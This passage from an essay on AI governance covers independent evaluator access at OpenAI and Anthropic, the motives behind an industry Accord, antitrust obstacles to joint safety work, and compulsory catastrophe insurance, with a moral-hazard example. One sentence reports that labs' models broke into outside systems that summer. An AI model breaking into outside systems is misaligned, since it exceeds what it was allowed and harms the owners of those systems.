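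Mowshowitz (2026) describes further terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI may remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts these restrictions with the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

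### Why the practice spread

The two labs explain their decisions differently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) begins with the company's own September promise and then mentions the Accord. Anthropic mainly argues that it wants to be accountable to the public but can't publish everything relevant, because some of the information would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can examine this information and publish their conclusions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* presents the work as a pilot. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI described the pilot as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier promise.

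The Accord can't have caused the original promises, because the two chief executives, Amodei and Altman, made them 17 days earlier. Altman made his in response to Amodei's on the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs all endorsed slower development within nine hours that Saturday. Imitation of a rival therefore seems a better explanation than government endorsement.

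Both labs had other reasons too. Their models had broken into outside systems that summer, which made independent checks more valuable to them. They may also have hoped to avoid stricter regulation by acting first. All these pressures arrived within about three months, so we can't use the dates to tell any more precisely which ones influenced the labs.

The Accord may have affected the form of OpenAI's programme. It calls only for an independent auditor or evaluator, which a short pilot can plausibly satisfy, whereas Altman had promised much more. An official minimum can thus give a company a respectable way to do less than it had offered, an effect usually left out of the endorsement explanation. Mowshowitz hopes that OpenAI will use the pilot as a bridge to full access, but it is too early to know whether it will.

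Google, Meta and xAI signed the same Accord. If they admit evaluators on the terms Altman originally promised, rivalry between labs will look like the main cause. If they offer only short pilots, the Accord's weaker wording will look more important.

### Cooperation that competition law discourages

AI labs may hesitate to agree on a costly safeguard even if each would adopt it alongside the others. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines the risk that US antitrust law would treat such an agreement as collusion. The law restricts agreements between competitors to reduce output, fix prices or divide up a market. A joint pause in development could look like an agreement to reduce output, and sharing details of safety work may reveal commercial plans.

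Fear of a lawsuit can deter labs from cooperating on safety, even if they would win the case. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators to explain what kinds of safety cooperation the law allows. Felstead suggests official guidance and legal protection for specified kinds of joint research, modelled on existing laws for other industries.

Antitrust law matters most for safeguards that a lab would accept only if its rivals did. The common rule in Gan's model is an example, because a private agreement among labs to follow it might be illegal. A government could therefore get labs to tolerate more overhead just by permitting them to cooperate. The Accord commits its signatories to meet regularly and develop safety standards. The president's approval may reassure their lawyers, but it doesn't change the antitrust statutes.

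### Insurers as private enforcers

Insurers could also make safeguards worth their cost, without a regulator choosing them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that this is most promising for catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers. The market already encourages some care toward customers, who may go elsewhere if a product harms them, but it does much less to protect other people.

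One reason is that a company can't pay more than it owns. Suppose that a lab with $10 billion could cause $100 billion of damage, and that a safeguard costing $200 million a year would reduce the annual probability from 1% to 0.5%. (These numbers are invented.)

| Situation | What the safeguard saves the lab each year |
|---|---|
| No insurance | 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million |
| Full insurance, and the insurer can verify the safeguard | 0.5% × $100 billion = $500 million |
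| Full insurance, and the insurer can't verify it | nothing |

Without insurance, the lab refuses the safeguard, although it would prevent $500 million of expected damage. An insurer that had to pay the full $100 billion would lower the lab's premium by about $500 million if the lab adopted the safeguard, so the lab would accept. But if the insurer can't tell whether the safeguard is in place, it charges the same premium either way. The lab then has even less reason to be careful than it had without insurance, a problem economists call moral hazard.

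Insurers can reduce moral hazard, the carelessness that insurance encourages, by inspecting a company, making it pay part of any loss, setting safety conditions, and refusing claims if the company broke them. They sometimes also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter laws. Trout thinks that whether these efforts outweigh the moral hazard depends on the kind of risk and how the insurance market works.

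Trout doubts that the right kind of insurance for AI would appear by itself, since ordinary policies usually exclude catastrophes. He proposes a law that would require a few major developers to insure specifically against catastrophic risks, ideally through one specialised insurer that they jointly owned. Each lab would then help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to want the other labs inspected. Trout would not let a lab satisfy the law through an insurer that it alone owned, because nobody outside the company would then bear the loss.

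Critics have found many cases in which insurers didn't act like regulators. Some charged too little to win customers. Others encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information that might be used against them in court. Competition makes underpricing worse, which is one reason Trout prefers a single insurer. But with few customers and no competitors, that insurer might become complacent or too close to the labs.

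Pricing is another difficulty, because insurers usually estimate risk from past claims and there has been no AI catastrophe. Trout replies that insurers have priced other rare disasters, including nuclear accidents and terrorism. Those cases are only partly comparable, because AI systems change much faster than nuclear reactors. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could benefit from compulsory insurance, though he states that the company did not fund the research.

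An insurer would also need evidence that labs don't publish. The frameworks that Stelling and her colleagues examined are mostly too vague to serve as insurance conditions, and METR's most informative evidence about Anthropic came from inside the company. Even with such evidence, an insurer couldn't cover the worst outcomes. If an AI catastrophe could destroy the insurer and everyone else, the premium would leave out much of the damage, and the lab would again have too little reason to pay to prevent it.
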